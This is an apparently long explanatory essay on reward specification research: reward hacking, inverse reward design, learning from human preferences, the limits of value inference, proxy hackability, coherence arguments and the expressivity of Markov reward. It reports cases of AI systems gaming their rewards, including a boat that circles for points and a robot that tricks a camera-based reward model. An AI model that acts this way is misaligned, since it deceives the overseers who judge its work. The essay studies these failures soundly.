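This is specification gaming, also called reward hacking, in which a system scores well in a way its designers did not want. DeepMind (2020) explains the CoastRunners case as a mistake in reward shaping, which means giving an agent rewards on the way to its goal so that it learns faster. Suppose the course has 20 targets worth 100 points each, so a boat that completes it gets 2,000. If three targets in the lagoon keep reappearing, a boat circling there gets 300 points per circuit, and after seven circuits it has 2,100 and can carry on. Designers can make shaping safe by basing the reward on changes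 in a measure of progress, so that going back loses as many points as going forward gained (with a small correction when there is a discount factor). A boat that returned to where it started would then gain nothing.

The fix was simple once somebody had watched the boat, since finishing time would have been a good reward for a race. The case shows that experts can misjudge what a reasonable-looking reward function encourages, but it doesn't rule out a correct one.

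The claim that designers would struggle to write a correct reward is more plausible for tasks such as driving in traffic, the example used in *Correlated Proxies* (2024). That paper describes hand-written rewards for complex tasks as "nearly always misspecified in practice", and *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) builds a mathematical model in which the true reward is "too complex to codify exactly". Both papers assume this claim without proving it. There is some experimental evidence on how often a wrong reward does damage. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes a study in which Pan and colleagues deliberately wrote imperfect rewards for nine settings. Training on them led to reward hacking in five.

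### Treating the written reward as evidence

If designers make mistakes, a robot might do better not to take their reward function literally. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) proposed that a robot should treat its reward function as an observation about what its designer wants. Singh and colleagues had asked which reward a designer should give a limited agent, but in this proposal the agent has to allow for the designer's limitations.

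"Inverse Reward Design" (2017) gives the example of a robot called Rob, which has to reach a target. Its designer, Alice, expects it to encounter dirt paths and grass, and writes a reward function that favours reaching the target quickly and keeping off the grass. She never thinks about lava, because there is none where she tests the robot. If Rob later encounters lava and takes her reward function literally, it has no reason to go round.

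Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that a designer is likely to write a reward function to the extent that it leads to good behaviour in the training environment, judged by what the designer truly wants. Rob can then reason backwards from what Alice wrote:

P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ [exp(β · w·φ̃) / Z̃(w)] · P(w)

Each w is a candidate for Alice's true reward function, a list of weights with one for each feature, such as dirt or grass. The weights she wrote are w̃, and M̃ is the training environment. φ̃ (phi) lists how much of each feature Rob would meet on average if it followed her written reward there. Multiplying each weight in w by the matching amount in φ̃ and adding the results gives w·φ̃, the true value of that behaviour if w is correct. β (beta) measures how good Alice is at designing rewards, P(w) is how plausible w was beforehand, and Z̃(w) adds up the same exponential for every reward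 function she could have written. Without Z̃(w), Rob would favour any w that gave all behaviour a high value.

Suppose that Rob's training route crosses eight cells of dirt, two of grass and no lava. Because the lava count is zero, w·φ̃ is the same whether the true weight on lava is −100, 0 or +100. Z̃(w) is the same too, because no route in the training environment touches lava. So if Rob assigned the three weights equal probability before seeing Alice's reward function, which leaves out lava, it still does afterwards.

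Rob's three possible weights average 0, so a robot that maximised expected reward would drive straight through the lava, just like one that took Alice literally. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead had the robot sample plausible reward functions and choose the route that does best under the worst of them. If the weight is −100, a shortcut across two lava cells scores −200 for the lava, so Rob goes round.

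The researchers tested inverse reward design in a simulated grid called Lavaland. In the simplest version, the robot had a detector for each type of ground, including lava. In a harder version, the robot had no lava detector and saw each cell as 50 numbers whose typical values depended on the terrain. The researchers fitted a written reward to 1,000 samples of dirt, grass and target cells, then put the robot on maps that were 5% lava. Robots that used inverse reward design entered lava less often than robots that took the reward literally.

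It also helped against a form of reward hacking. In one test, two sensors gave matching readings for every cell during training, but afterwards one read lava as a target and the other read it as grass. The robot could not determine which sensor Alice had meant to rely on, so it went to a target that both sensors identified.

The method did worse when a classifier first sorted each cell into one of the known terrain types. The classifier had no category for lava, so it was likely to label at least one lava cell as a target. More generally, the robot's uncertainty about the reward is limited to the candidate reward functions it is given. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that the method will not work well unless the prior includes a reasonable approximation to the true reward, and they considered only rewards that are weighted sums of features. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up,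 is less restrictive about the form of the true reward but still needs a prior over the possibilities. A robot that assumes the worst about anything new will also avoid good things, such as a giant pot of gold.

Inverse Reward Design shows that a machine can have an explicitly written reward function without being committed to maximising it. But the machine's makers still fix in advance the candidate reward functions, the prior over them and the assumption that the designer was roughly competent.

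### Learning the reward from comparisons

Some behaviour is hard to describe in code but easy to recognise. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) therefore used people's comparisons of behaviour to train a network, the reward model, to supply the rewards. Their system runs three processes at once. The agent acts and learns from the reward model's current scores. The system picks pairs of clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and a person chooses the better clip in each pair. The reward model adjusts its scores to fit all the choices so far.

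To learn from a choice, the reward model needs to turn its scores into a prediction about which clip the person will choose. If r̂ is the model's estimated reward for each moment, the predicted probability is:

P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(Σr̂ for clip 1) / [exp(Σr̂ for clip 1) + exp(Σr̂ for clip 2)]

If clip 1 has a total of 2 and clip 2 a total of 1, the probability that the person picks clip 1 is 0.73. Chess ratings work similarly, in that the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. The reward model's loss is calculated like a language model's, and is 0.31 if the person picks clip 1 and 1.31 if they pick clip 2. Because people sometimes make mistakes even when the answer is obvious, the researchers also assumed a 10% chance that the person chose at random, which lowers the 0.73 to 0.71.

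| Task | Comparisons by people | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robot tasks | 700 per task | Nearly matched RL with the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 per game | Varied from better than RL to failing the first level |
| Backflips by a one-legged robot | 900, in under an hour | Did repeated backflips, landing upright |
| Running on one leg | 800, in under an hour | Learned the behaviour |
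| Driving level with other cars | About 1,300 | Mostly succeeded, but changes of background confused it |

The people who gave feedback on the standard robot tasks and games were mostly contractors who had read a one- or two-sentence description of the task. They took three to five seconds per comparison and spent between 30 minutes and five hours in total on each task. They saw less than 1% of what the agent did. For an Atari game, the researchers estimated the cost at about $36 for labour at the US minimum wage and $25 for computing.

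In some cases, people's choices were a better training signal than the hand-written reward. In the racing game Enduro, an agent exploring at random rarely overtakes another car, so it rarely earns points. People gave the agent credit for getting closer, and it learned more from their choices than the same kind of agent learned from the score.

The timing of the feedback also mattered. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and repeated the same rally indefinitely. The reward model had learned only part of the goal from the early clips, and the agent then moved on to behaviour that those clips did not cover.

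A person who judges clips can also be wrong about what they show. Skalse and colleagues mention a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead put itself between the object and the camera, which tricked the reward model. More comparisons from the same camera angle might not correct this.

Like the Minecraft agent, the agents of Christiano and colleagues learned from a reward function that nobody had written by hand. Developers later used the same method to adjust language models. The agents' success is good evidence that rewards don't always have to be explicitly specified, at least for tasks where people can judge behavior from a two-second clip. But the reward model still supplied rewards throughout training, so the work doesn't show that an agent can do without them.

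### What behaviour can't reveal

A machine can infer a reward from the comparisons people make. It could also watch what people do in ordinary life and infer the reward function that best explains their behaviour, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. This is difficult because people make mistakes. A person who orders dessert every night while trying to lose weight may value dessert more than they admit, or may have poor self-control.

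To separate what somebody wants from how well they pursue it, Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a pair. R is the person's reward function. The planner, p, is the process that turns R into behaviour, including all of the person's biases. The person's policy is then p(R). A machine that knows the policy has to work backwards to the pair, and many pairs produce exactly the same policy:

- The person is perfectly rational, with a reward of 1 for whatever they actually do and 0 for anything else.
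- The person is perfectly anti-rational and always takes the worst available action, with a reward of −1 for whatever they actually do and 0 for anything else.
- The person has a reward of 0 for everything, and their planner produces the same behaviour regardless of reward.

Flipping the signs in the correct pair also gives a pair that fits the same behavior. A person who imperfectly pursues R behaves identically to someone who wants −R and makes every choice backwards.

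Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a poker player, Alice, who holds a very strong hand. Her opponent, Bob, can beat it only with one unlikely pair of cards, but he is betting confidently. Alice matches his bet. She may want the money and have worked out that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the better hand. In this situation the two reward functions are exact opposites, but both explain her bet.

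Watching what a real Alice does when she knows Bob's cards would help only if one assumes that she is reasonably good at getting what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann's result holds even if the machine is given what the person would do in every possible situation, so further observation would add nothing.

A common response to having too many explanations is to prefer the simplest, as Legg and Hutter did when they weighted environments by the length of their shortest program. Armstrong and Mindermann apply the same measure to planners and rewards, and it favours the wrong ones. Running p on R reproduces the person's policy, so adding a few instructions to a program that describes any correct pair gives a program that describes the policy. No correct pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy. The three pairs in the list are about as simple as the policy, because building each of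 them from it takes only a few lines of code.

A realistic pair of planner and reward function contains more information. Armstrong and Mindermann mention experiments in which irrelevant numbers changed what people would pay for goods, and ask why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic planner has to include that difference, along with every other bias and its exact size.

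Suppose it takes 1,000 bits to describe Alice's policy, 1,020 bits to describe one of the three simple pairs and 1,300 bits to describe a realistic pair. If each extra bit halves a pair's probability, the machine will assign the realistic pair a probability 2²⁸⁰ times lower than the simple one. Even if the machine ruled out the three simple pairs, the sign-flipped version of the realistic pair needs only two extra minus signs, so simplicity would barely distinguish what Alice wants from its opposite.

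Armstrong and Mindermann adapt an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the machine does, some reward function that fits all the evidence makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

Only part of the argument is proved. Theorems show that many pairs fit the same behaviour and that, if length is measured in a reasonable programming language, the simple pairs are close to the minimum length. The claim that realistic pairs are much longer is a conjecture. The evidence offered for it is that people disagree about what is rational and that nobody has found a simple way to get from behaviour to values.

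The result shows that a machine cannot learn human values from behaviour if simplicity is its only assumption, however much data and computing power it has. A machine with further assumptions might still learn them. People must share some such assumptions, because they constantly judge what others want and when others are being irrational, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions" and hope that a small number will be enough.

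The practical methods above already contain assumptions of this kind. Christiano and colleagues assume that people usually choose the clip they like better. Under the opposite assumption, the same 900 comparisons would produce a reward model with its signs reversed, and an agent trained on it would avoid backflips. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that Alice's reward function works well where she tested it. Nobody would dispute the assumption for a backflip, but for the person who orders dessert every night, the choice of assumption largely determines what the machine will conclude about their values.

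### When an approximate reward is safe to maximise

Designers may accept that their reward function, whether written or learned, is only a proxy for the true one, and still hope that a higher return on the proxy never means less of what they want. Skalse and colleagues call a proxy "unhackable" if no change of policy can raise its expected return while lowering the expected true return.

They illustrate the idea with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Its owner values each clean room at 1 but may ask for only some of them. The table compares three ways the robot could behave, the last added here to show the effect of randomness.

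| Behaviour | True reward | Proxy: attic and bedroom | Proxy: attic only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean the attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Clean the bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Always clean the kitchen, and toss a coin for the attic | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With the attic-only proxy, the robot prefers cleaning the attic to cleaning the other two rooms, and the owner prefers the reverse, so the proxy is hackable. If the owner asks for the attic and the bedroom, the robot is indifferent between the first two rows, which is harmless. This proxy never reverses the owner's preferences as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. But if the robot can decide whether to clean a room by tossing a coin, the proxy ranks the first row above the third, while the owner ranks them the other way around.

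Skalse and colleagues prove that if an agent can choose its actions with any probabilities, a proxy reward is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two functions treats all policies as equally good. This is because expected reward changes in proportion to how often the agent does each thing, so one can always construct policies between any two others.

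Suppose the proxy and the true reward agree about the best and worst policies, and both are rescaled so that the best scores 1 and the worst scores 0. (If they disagree about the best policy, the proxy is already hackable.) Suppose also that they score some other policy differently, say 0.6 under the proxy and 0.3 under the true reward. An agent that follows the best policy with probability 0.45, and otherwise the worst, scores 0.45 under both. Switching from this mixture to the other policy raises the proxy from 0.45 to 0.6 and lowers the true reward from 0.45 to 0.3. To prevent this, the two rewards must score every policy the same. This version of the proof requires agents that can choose a policy at random once and stick with it. Skalse and colleagues extend it to agents that randomise afresh at every step.

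Restricting the agent to policies that score nearly as high as possible under the proxy, or to policies with only a little randomness, doesn't help, because both sets still contain a continuous range of policies. Restricting it to a finite list does help. As long as the listed policies don't all behave alike, every true reward has an unhackable proxy that isn't just a copy of it or a constant. But to check whether a particular proxy is unhackable, a designer has to compare it with the true reward, which they don't have.

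Skalse and colleagues conclude that even a reward for a narrow task, such as washing dishes, is hackable as a proxy for everything people care about, because some ways of washing more dishes make other things worse.

They also say that their definition is "arguably too strict", because it counts a proxy as hackable if some excellent behaviour scores badly, even when no agent would come across that behaviour. Their example is a robot that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. A hackable proxy will not necessarily be hacked. They wrote in 2022 that developers had usually managed, with some care, to avoid reward hacking in practice.

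*Correlated Proxies* later proposed a looser definition, in which a proxy has to correlate with the true reward for some reference policy, such as a system's current behaviour. Hacking occurs only if maximising the proxy produces a policy worse than the reference. If the current hospital robot delivers eight packages in ten, a new one that delivers six has hacked its reward and one that delivers nine has not, even if a better reward would have led to ten. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this definition to show that, under the paper's assumptions, its method of correcting a reward function avoids hacking.

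The theorem therefore rules out a general guarantee that an approximate reward function is safe however the agent improves its score. It does not establish how likely an agent is to do harm with a particular one. Yudkowsky's stronger claim, that small errors lead to disaster, needs further premises. Skalse and colleagues cite a 2020 result by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell that comes closer to supporting it. If a proxy leaves out some features people care about, maximising it can make the true reward arbitrarily low, but only under certain conditions, such as each extra unit of a good thing being worth less than the one before. Skalse and colleagues say that nobody has rigorously established the more general claim that slight errors could be catastrophic because capable agents seek power.

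### Millidge's case for learned reward models

Beren Millidge, then working with the AI safety company Conjecture, argued in 2022 that AGIs with a hardcoded utility function were dangerous and, at least for complex goals, probably impossible to build. People often imagined an AGI as a planner attached to a fixed utility function. The planner predicts where each plan would lead, the utility function scores each prediction, and the agent carries out the plan with the highest score. Millidge objected that this design requires code that can score any possible state of the world, and nobody knows how to write it.

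He tried to write one for a machine whose goal is to have as many paperclips as possible, a goal that is easy to state in words. The function's input could be what the machine observes, such as camera images. The programmers would then need to know what a universe full of paperclips looks like. The machine would also get credit only for paperclips it could see, so it would score higher by keeping them in view than by leaving to make more. If it added a new sensor or replaced a camera, the function might stop working.

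Alternatively, the function could take the machine's own internal model of the world as its input, which can include paperclips that are out of sight. But a machine that learns will change how it represents the world, and code written for the old representation won't work with the new one. Even if the representation eventually stopped changing, programmers would have to understand, before the machine existed, the internal concepts of something much more intelligent than they are.

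Millidge concluded that AGIs will need a learned reward model, trained on examples of situations paired with scores, though he acknowledged that he could not prove it. He explained that chess and Go programs seem to be exceptions because the rules of the game define both what a position is and what counts as winning, so programmers can write the goal exactly.

Millidge thought this had mixed implications for alignment. A learned model could drift as the machine had new experiences, or learn the wrong thing from its examples. A planner would also tend to exploit the model's errors, since finding a strange plan that the model overrates is often easier than finding a good one. On the other hand, people could correct a learned model with more data. If the model used the same kind of network as the rest of the machine, Millidge expected its representation of values to improve about as fast as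 the machine's other abilities. And if the planner pushed the model beyond what it had learned, he expected incoherent behaviour rather than the competent pursuit of an alien goal.

Millidge's readers disputed that last step in particular. One agreed that an AGI's utility function would have to be learned, but replied that a broken one would not necessarily make an agent incoherent. A machine that plans well will pursue whatever its utility function ranks highest, however bizarre. If the learned function came to depend on the machine's sensor readings instead of what they were meant to measure, the machine could protect and inflate those readings very competently. This objection is convincing against Millidge's optimism, because errors in a learned model can be consistent as well as random, but it does not weaken his argument against hardcoding.

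Other replies concerned his terms. Millidge had used AIXI as his main example of an agent with a fixed utility function, and one reader pointed out that AIXI only receives rewards and has no utility function. Another complained that he had conflated several things, including the reward that trains an agent, the agent's predictions of that reward, and a learned model that supplies rewards during training.

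That complaint limits the argument's scope, because Millidge's difficulties arise for code that must score any imagined future by what its designers want. A reward function used for training only has to score what actually happens and can be much cruder. Programmers could write one that takes a few sensor readings, as hunger depends on signals from the body, and let the agent learn which situations lead to reward. The agent would still need a learned value function to compare plans, as Millidge says, but the reward function that trained it could be short, fixed and written by hand.

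## The "reward is enough" debate and the theorems on what reward can express (2017–2024)

Millidge asked whether anybody could write an AGI's utility function by hand, and assumed that an AGI would have one. Yudkowsky had already argued for that assumption, claiming that any sufficiently competent agent behaves as if it had a utility function, regardless of who built it or how they trained it. If Yudkowsky is right, even a sufficiently competent machine that never received a reward would behave like a maximiser.

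### Agents that waste nothing

Yudkowsky begins *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) with a pizza customer who prefers onion to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. The customer has a mushroom slice and pays a penny to swap it for pineapple. They then swap pineapple for onion and onion for mushroom, both for free, and end up with the slice they started with and one penny less. Yudkowsky calls this a dominated strategy, meaning another strategy (here, keeping the first slice) certainly does better. No set of scores for the three toppings could fit the customer's preferences, because each topping would need a higher score than the next in the cycle.

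His second example is Robert, a hospital administrator who wants to save as many lives as possible with a fixed budget. A liver transplant costs $1,000,000 and saves one life, while a dialysis machine costs $100,000 and saves three. If Robert buys the transplant and turns down the machine, he spends ten times as much to save two fewer lives. If no rearrangement of his spending would save more lives, his choices fit a single price per life, apart from complications with options too big for the budget.

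Robert may never have thought of a price. If he accepts everything that costs less than $500,000 per life and rejects everything above $600,000, a price of $510,000 describes his choices as well as one of $590,000. Yudkowsky says explicitly that his argument is about how an observer can view Robert's behaviour, and that it proves nothing about a number in Robert's head.

He also says that his examples are not proofs, and that the real theorems are more difficult. *There are no coherence theorems*, a 2023 reply, denies that those theorems support the general claim. One difficulty is that people sometimes have no preference between two things. Suppose a customer prefers a fresh slice to a stale one but can't compare either with a salad. They might wastefully swap the fresh slice for the salad and then the salad for the stale slice. They can avoid this by never accepting anything worse than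 what they have already given up, yet no scores fit their preferences, because the salad would need the same score as both slices, and the slices have different scores.

In 2018, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah raised a different objection in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*. He accepted that expected utility theory describes good reasoning but denied that it can be used to predict what a competent machine will do. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* reduces his case to the premises that any behaviour maximises some utility function and that not all behaviour is goal-directed. It accepts that the argument is sound within its limits.

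The first premise is easy to check if the utility function can depend on a whole history. For the customer who went round in a circle, a utility function could assign 1 to the exact history in which they hold mushroom, pay a penny for pineapple, take onion and return to mushroom, and 0 to every other history. The customer maximised that function. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* points out that one can construct such a function for any history of behaviour.

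Yudkowsky's examples avoid the problem because he specifies what the agents care about. Robert wants to save lives, and the customer wants to keep their pennies. The argument can rule out behaviour as wasteful only once those goals are specified.

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replied to Shah that coherence can push agents towards goals without logically guaranteeing them. This is plausible for many machines. If developers select trading programs by how much money they have at the end of each day, they will discard programs that repeatedly pay to trade their way back to what they already held. But here the pressure comes from the developers' decision to select for money, and no theorem about consistency can settle how people train a machine.

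The argument that AGI requires a reward function because any agent can be described as a maximiser is therefore weak. A utility function over whole histories can be made to fit any agent, as it was for the dishwasher, so the fit is no evidence about what an AGI needs. A short utility function over outcomes, such as Robert's count of lives, would be much more informative, but finding out whether it fits requires examining the machine.

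### From pebbles to general intelligence

*Reward is enough*, a 2021 paper by David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton, makes the bolder claim that intelligence, and every ability that goes with it, can be explained as a means of getting more reward. The paper distinguishes this from the trivial point that rewarding an agent for a particular ability, such as naming objects, can produce that ability. It hypothesizes that abilities appear even when nobody rewards them directly, because the agent needs them to get reward for something else.

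To maximize its cleanliness score, for example, the kitchen robot would have to understand conversation, so that it could predict messes, and persuade young children to be tidier. The squirrel would need much the same abilities if it were rewarded for surviving longer or avoiding pain instead of relieving hunger. Silver and colleagues therefore suspect that the choice of reward matters little for producing intelligence. They imagine an agent that gets +1 for every round pebble it collects. It might have to learn about tides, invent tools, recruit helpers and eventually found a company.

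"Reward Is Enough" uses AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games, as its main evidence. In Go, AlphaZero received a reward of 0 until the end of the game, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. Earlier researchers had treated openings, local tactics and endgames as separate problems and struggled to combine the solutions. AlphaZero learned them all together, with winning as its only goal.

The argument that reward could lead to AGI depends on two further claims. The first is that an agent needs general intelligence to maximise reward in a rich enough environment, just as a squirrel needs many abilities to keep itself fed. The second is that an agent learning by trial and error would acquire the abilities its environment requires. Silver and colleagues call this second claim a conjecture. They give no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need, and they admit that Go, chess,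 Atari games and robotic gripping are far narrower than the natural world.

Maximising reward may not require the abilities that the pebble story suggests, because the best policy depends on how the agent values the future. Suppose an agent can collect 100 pebbles a day by hand, or spend two years setting up a quarry that will yield 100,000 a day. With a discount factor of 0.99 per day, collecting by hand is worth 10,000 and the quarry about 6,500. The best policy is to keep collecting by hand, which requires no engineering or helpers. An agent that maximised its average reward over an endless life would instead build the quarry.

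### "Enough" and "necessary"

Whether reward is also necessary depends on its rivals. Silver and colleagues consider several and argue that each falls short:

- Learning to predict observations helps an agent understand its experience but does not tell it what to do.
- Minimising surprise, as in active inference, does not produce an intelligence that people can direct towards many different goals.
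- Learning from a fixed set of data works mainly for problems that the data already solve. Records of squirrels collecting nuts won't show anybody how to build a nut harvester.

Silver and colleagues' discussion of imitation matters most for the question of AGI. They allow that a machine with enough data could conceivably acquire every human ability by copying people. They object that such a machine could not pursue non-human goals in non-human environments, and that it might not find creative solutions that people have never demonstrated. But a machine with every human ability would already count as an AGI, so they rule out imitation only by setting a higher standard than AGI.

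"Reward is enough" also rejects each alternative to reward separately. Prediction alone provides no principle for choosing actions, but a system that learned both to predict the world and to imitate people would have one. The paper's brief discussion therefore gives some reasons to expect reward to be useful, but does not show that it is necessary.

The hypothesis also doesn't require anyone to write the reward down. In a footnote, *Reward is enough* suggests that cleanliness could be whatever a person decides on occasional inspection, and the paper lists ratings, questionnaires and spoken comments as other possible sources of reward. It also allows for built-in knowledge. A newborn gazelle may have to flee from a lion before it can learn about lions, so evolution, or the designer of an artificial agent, has to supply that knowledge in advance. Someone could accept everything in the paper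 and still think that an AGI needs some hardwired routines but no hand-written reward function.

### One number or several

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, accepted that reward might produce intelligence but objected to its being a single number. They favoured a vector reward, a list with one number for each objective. A hospital robot might receive one score for speed and another for safety. Silver and colleagues had said that a single reward can represent several objectives by giving each a weight and adding them up. Vamplew and colleagues replied that some good compromises never get the highest total, whatever the weights.

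Suppose the robot can rush, scoring 10 for speed and 0 for safety; crawl, scoring 0 for speed and 10 for safety; or travel carefully, scoring 4 for each. With equal weights of one half, rushing and crawling are each worth 5 and careful travel is worth 4. Any other weighting raises either rushing or crawling above 5. Careful travel is worth 4 under every weighting, so it is never the best option. A hospital that judged each journey by its lower score would choose careful travel.

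The example depends on the hospital caring about each journey. If it cared only about long-run averages, the robot could choose between rushing and crawling by tossing a coin and average 5 on both scores, which beats 4 on both. Whether weights are good enough therefore depends on whether people care only about averages.

Vamplew and colleagues also point to lexicographic preferences, which rank one objective strictly above another, as a dictionary sorts words by their first letter before looking at the second. A hospital that ranked safety above speed in this way would consider speed only when choosing between equally safe plans. No penalty for injuries can reproduce this preference. With +10 for a delivery and −1,000 for an injury, the robot will accept up to a 1% chance of injury to make one more delivery. Raising the penalty to a million lowers the acceptable risk to 1 in 100,000, but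 not to zero. But a hospital with this preference would never let the robot leave its charger, since every trip carries some risk. It is doubtful that many people actually hold such preferences, even if they say they do.

Vamplew and colleagues also make the more practical argument that keeping separate scores helps an agent adapt when its goals change. An agent with separate scores for speed and safety can work out its new best behaviour as soon as the hospital changes its priorities, whereas one that saw only the combined number has no record of how safe each route was. Separate scores also make it easier to explain a decision afterwards and to notice when a situation calls for a trade-off nobody foresaw. In one of their examples, a parrot gets loose in an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against damage to products. The system could recognise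 its own uncertainty and hand the decision to a person, or shut down if nobody is available.

Their evidence from biology is less convincing. They argue that no single signal could combine animals' many drives, because pain needs an immediate response while hunger can wait for hours or days. But in Singh and colleagues' simulated agents, a single reward function covered both hunger and thirst. A reward function that receives signals about the body can make pain urgent and mild hunger unimportant.

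Vamplew and colleagues also raise safety concerns. They compare the pebble collector to the thought experiment about a machine that uses up the world's resources to make paperclips, and they criticise Silver and colleagues for encouraging work on AGI without suggesting a reward that would align it with people. Splitting the reward into parts may make mistakes easier to see, but somebody still has to choose the objectives and a rule for trading them off. Designers therefore have to specify more for a vector reward than for a single number, and the proposal still relies on explicit reward functions.

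### Teaching a bird to sing

Steven Byrnes made a different objection in his 2021 post *Reward Is Not Enough*. He asked how one would design the reward for a young songbird that has to practise singing and also decide how to divide its time between singing and other activities, such as foraging. The bird has a built-in circuit that judges how good each attempt at the song sounds.

Suppose the circuit scores the bird's singing from 0 to 10, and a minute of foraging earns a reward of 3. If the reward for singing equals the score, a beginner that scores 1 will find foraging more rewarding and give up singing when it most needs to practise. If the reward is instead 10 minus the score, the beginner gets 9 for singing and practises a great deal, but it learns to sing badly because worse notes earn more. Rewarding improvement also fails, because a bird that improves by 0.01 per attempt gets almost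 nothing for singing, however important the song will be later.

A different formula, 10 plus the score minus twice the bird's recent average, would solve the problem only if the bird gave little weight to later rewards. A beginner with an average of 1 would get about 9 for singing, an expert with an average of 9 would get about 1, and both would get more for a better note than for a worse one. But raising one score by 1 earns an extra 1 now and, by raising the average, reduces later rewards by a total of 2, so a bird that looked far enough ahead would keep its singing poor.

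Byrnes's solution is two learners with separate rewards. The part of the brain that controls the voice learns from the quality of the song, and the part that decides what to do next gets a reward for practising.

Defenders of a single reward can answer that a bird would need to practise singing and forage sensibly to maximise its number of offspring. This is true of ideal behaviour, but a bird can't learn within one life from a reward that arrives when its chicks hatch, if it arrives at all. The songbird is therefore evidence against the conjecture about learning, not against the idea that one can understand the bird's behaviour as serving a single goal. It also suggests that learners with limited foresight and experience may need more built-in machinery than one scoring rule. In the songbird, the circuit that judges song and the connection that sends each reward to the right part of the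 brain are both hardwired.

### Tasks that no Markov reward can express

The arguments over one number or several raise a question that mathematics can answer, namely which tasks a reward function can express. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, considered Markov rewards, which depend only on the agent's latest situation and action and not on anything earlier. They imagined a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind and must convey it to an agent, Bob, through such a reward. They allowed Alice to define her task in three ways:

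- She can list the policies she finds acceptable, and the reward must make all of these equally good and better than every other policy.
- She can rank policies, for example as great, good and bad, and leave some pairs unranked.
- She can rank trajectories, which are sequences of situations and actions of a fixed length. This lets her say that she wants Bob to reach the goal safely within 30 steps, or failing that to reach a halfway point within 20.

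For each type, Abel and colleagues proved that some tasks have no suitable Markov reward. A robot that alternates between two wards gives a simple case. In each ward it shows either a red or a blue light. The hospital wants the lights to match, but doesn't mind which colour the robot uses. Suppose that the designer tries these rewards, ignoring the discount factor for simplicity:

| | Red | Blue |
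|---|---|---|
| Ward 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Ward 2 | 2 | 4 |

Showing red in both wards earns 3 + 2 = 5 per round, and showing blue in both earns 1 + 4 = 5, so the two acceptable policies tie. But showing red in ward 1 and blue in ward 2 earns 3 + 4 = 7, more than either of them. The remaining policy earns 1 + 2 = 3.

Changing the numbers in the table doesn't help. The two matching policies together use each entry once, and so do the two mismatched ones, so both pairs have the same total. If each matching policy earns the highest possible amount, M, the mismatched pair must also total 2M. Neither mismatched policy can earn more than M, so both earn exactly M, and all four policies are optimal. A discount factor changes how much each ward counts but not the argument. Allowing one matching policy to be slightly worse than the other doesn't help either, because if both still earned more than both mismatched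 policies, the two pairs would have different totals.

In Abel and colleagues' own version, the agent must take a different action in each of two states, which is the same problem with the colours swapped in one ward. In their related grid example, the agent may walk in any direction as long as it always walks in the same one.

They also found an efficient method for deciding whether a suitable reward exists. It relies on the fact that a policy's return is the sum, over all situations and actions, of the reward for each multiplied by how often the policy produces it (with later occurrences discounted). For a list of acceptable policies, the method works as follows:

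1. Calculate those frequencies for every acceptable policy, and for every policy that differs from an acceptable one in a single action.
2. Treat the rewards as unknowns. Require all acceptable policies to have equal returns, and each of the near-misses to have a return lower by at least some margin.
3. Use linear programming, a standard technique for problems of this form, to find the rewards that make the margin as large as possible.
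4. If the margin is above zero, output the rewards. Otherwise report that no Markov reward will do.

For the matching lights, the largest possible margin is zero. The method is fast only if rewards can take any value. If the designer must choose from a fixed set of numbers, the problem belongs to a class of problems with no known fast general method.

Inexpressible tasks are not rare. The researchers tested 200 random lists of acceptable policies for each setting, mostly in worlds with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some lists had no suitable reward. The share of lists with a suitable reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. But random lists are a poor guide to what people want, since nobody would choose tasks at random.

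The limit is often easy to get round. If the robot's situation includes the colour of the last light it showed, the designer can give a reward of +1 for a match. The theorem restricts only reward functions that have no memory of past events. But a reward that depended on the entire past would be much harder to learn from, because no situation would ever occur twice.

### The conditions for the reward hypothesis

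Bowling and colleagues took a more general approach in a paper first released in 2022. They started from what a designer would like to happen, expressed as preferences over histories and over gambles between histories, rather than from which policies the designer accepts. They then worked out exactly which conditions these preferences must meet for the reward hypothesis to be true. The hypothesis is that every goal amounts to maximising an expected total of rewards.

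Their first four conditions come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory:

- Completeness means that, given any two options, the person prefers one or finds them equally good.
- Transitivity means that somebody who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Independence means that somebody who prefers A to B also prefers a gamble between A and C to the same gamble between B and C.
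- Continuity means that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

The pizza customer violates transitivity, and the customer who can't compare slices with salad violates completeness. Bowling and colleagues mention that some philosophers consider justice and mercy impossible to compare. The hospital that puts safety absolutely first violates continuity, because it would reject any gamble with any chance of injury, however small.

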